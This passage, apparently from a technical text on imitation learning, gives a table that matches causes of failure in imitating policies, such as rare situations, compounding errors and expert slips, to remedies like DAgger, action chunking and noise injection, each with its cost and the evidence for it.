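An engineer can usually narrow down the cause by examining failed runs, then choose a remedy from the table below. The table includes three remedies from earlier sections: weight averaging for training noise, and a larger network or an extra sensor for an imitator that can't represent the expert.

| Cause of failure | Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
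| Known situation missing or rare in the data | Targeted collection | Someone must know the situation and recreate it | Good in simulated driving, early on robots |
| Recorded situation with too little weight in training | Tail-weighted loss | Larger errors on easy cases | One small driving simulation |
| Situation nobody anticipated | Stopping or handing over | Unfinished tasks | Mainly proofs |
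| Growing errors, environment stable without feedback | Action chunking | Slower reactions | Proof and simulated tasks |
| Growing errors, environment unstable without feedback | Noise injection | Disturbed experts may fall | Proof and simulated rewards |
| Mistakes that the expert could correct | DAgger | Expert's time in every round | Constructed cases, mixed robot results |
| Expert that often slips | Queries in the imitator's own states | Expert's time in every round | Proof, tests on arithmetic and language tasks |
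| Network too small or information missing | Larger network, extra sensor or, for a small network, OVI | Computation, hardware or expert's time | Simulated tasks, some robot results |
| Expert's own failures | Reinforcement learning | Practice runs that may fail, and a way to judge success | Failures roughly halved on some robot tasks, but no direct test against the expert |
| Training noise | Weight averaging | Almost none | Strong on the simulated walker, weak on real arms |
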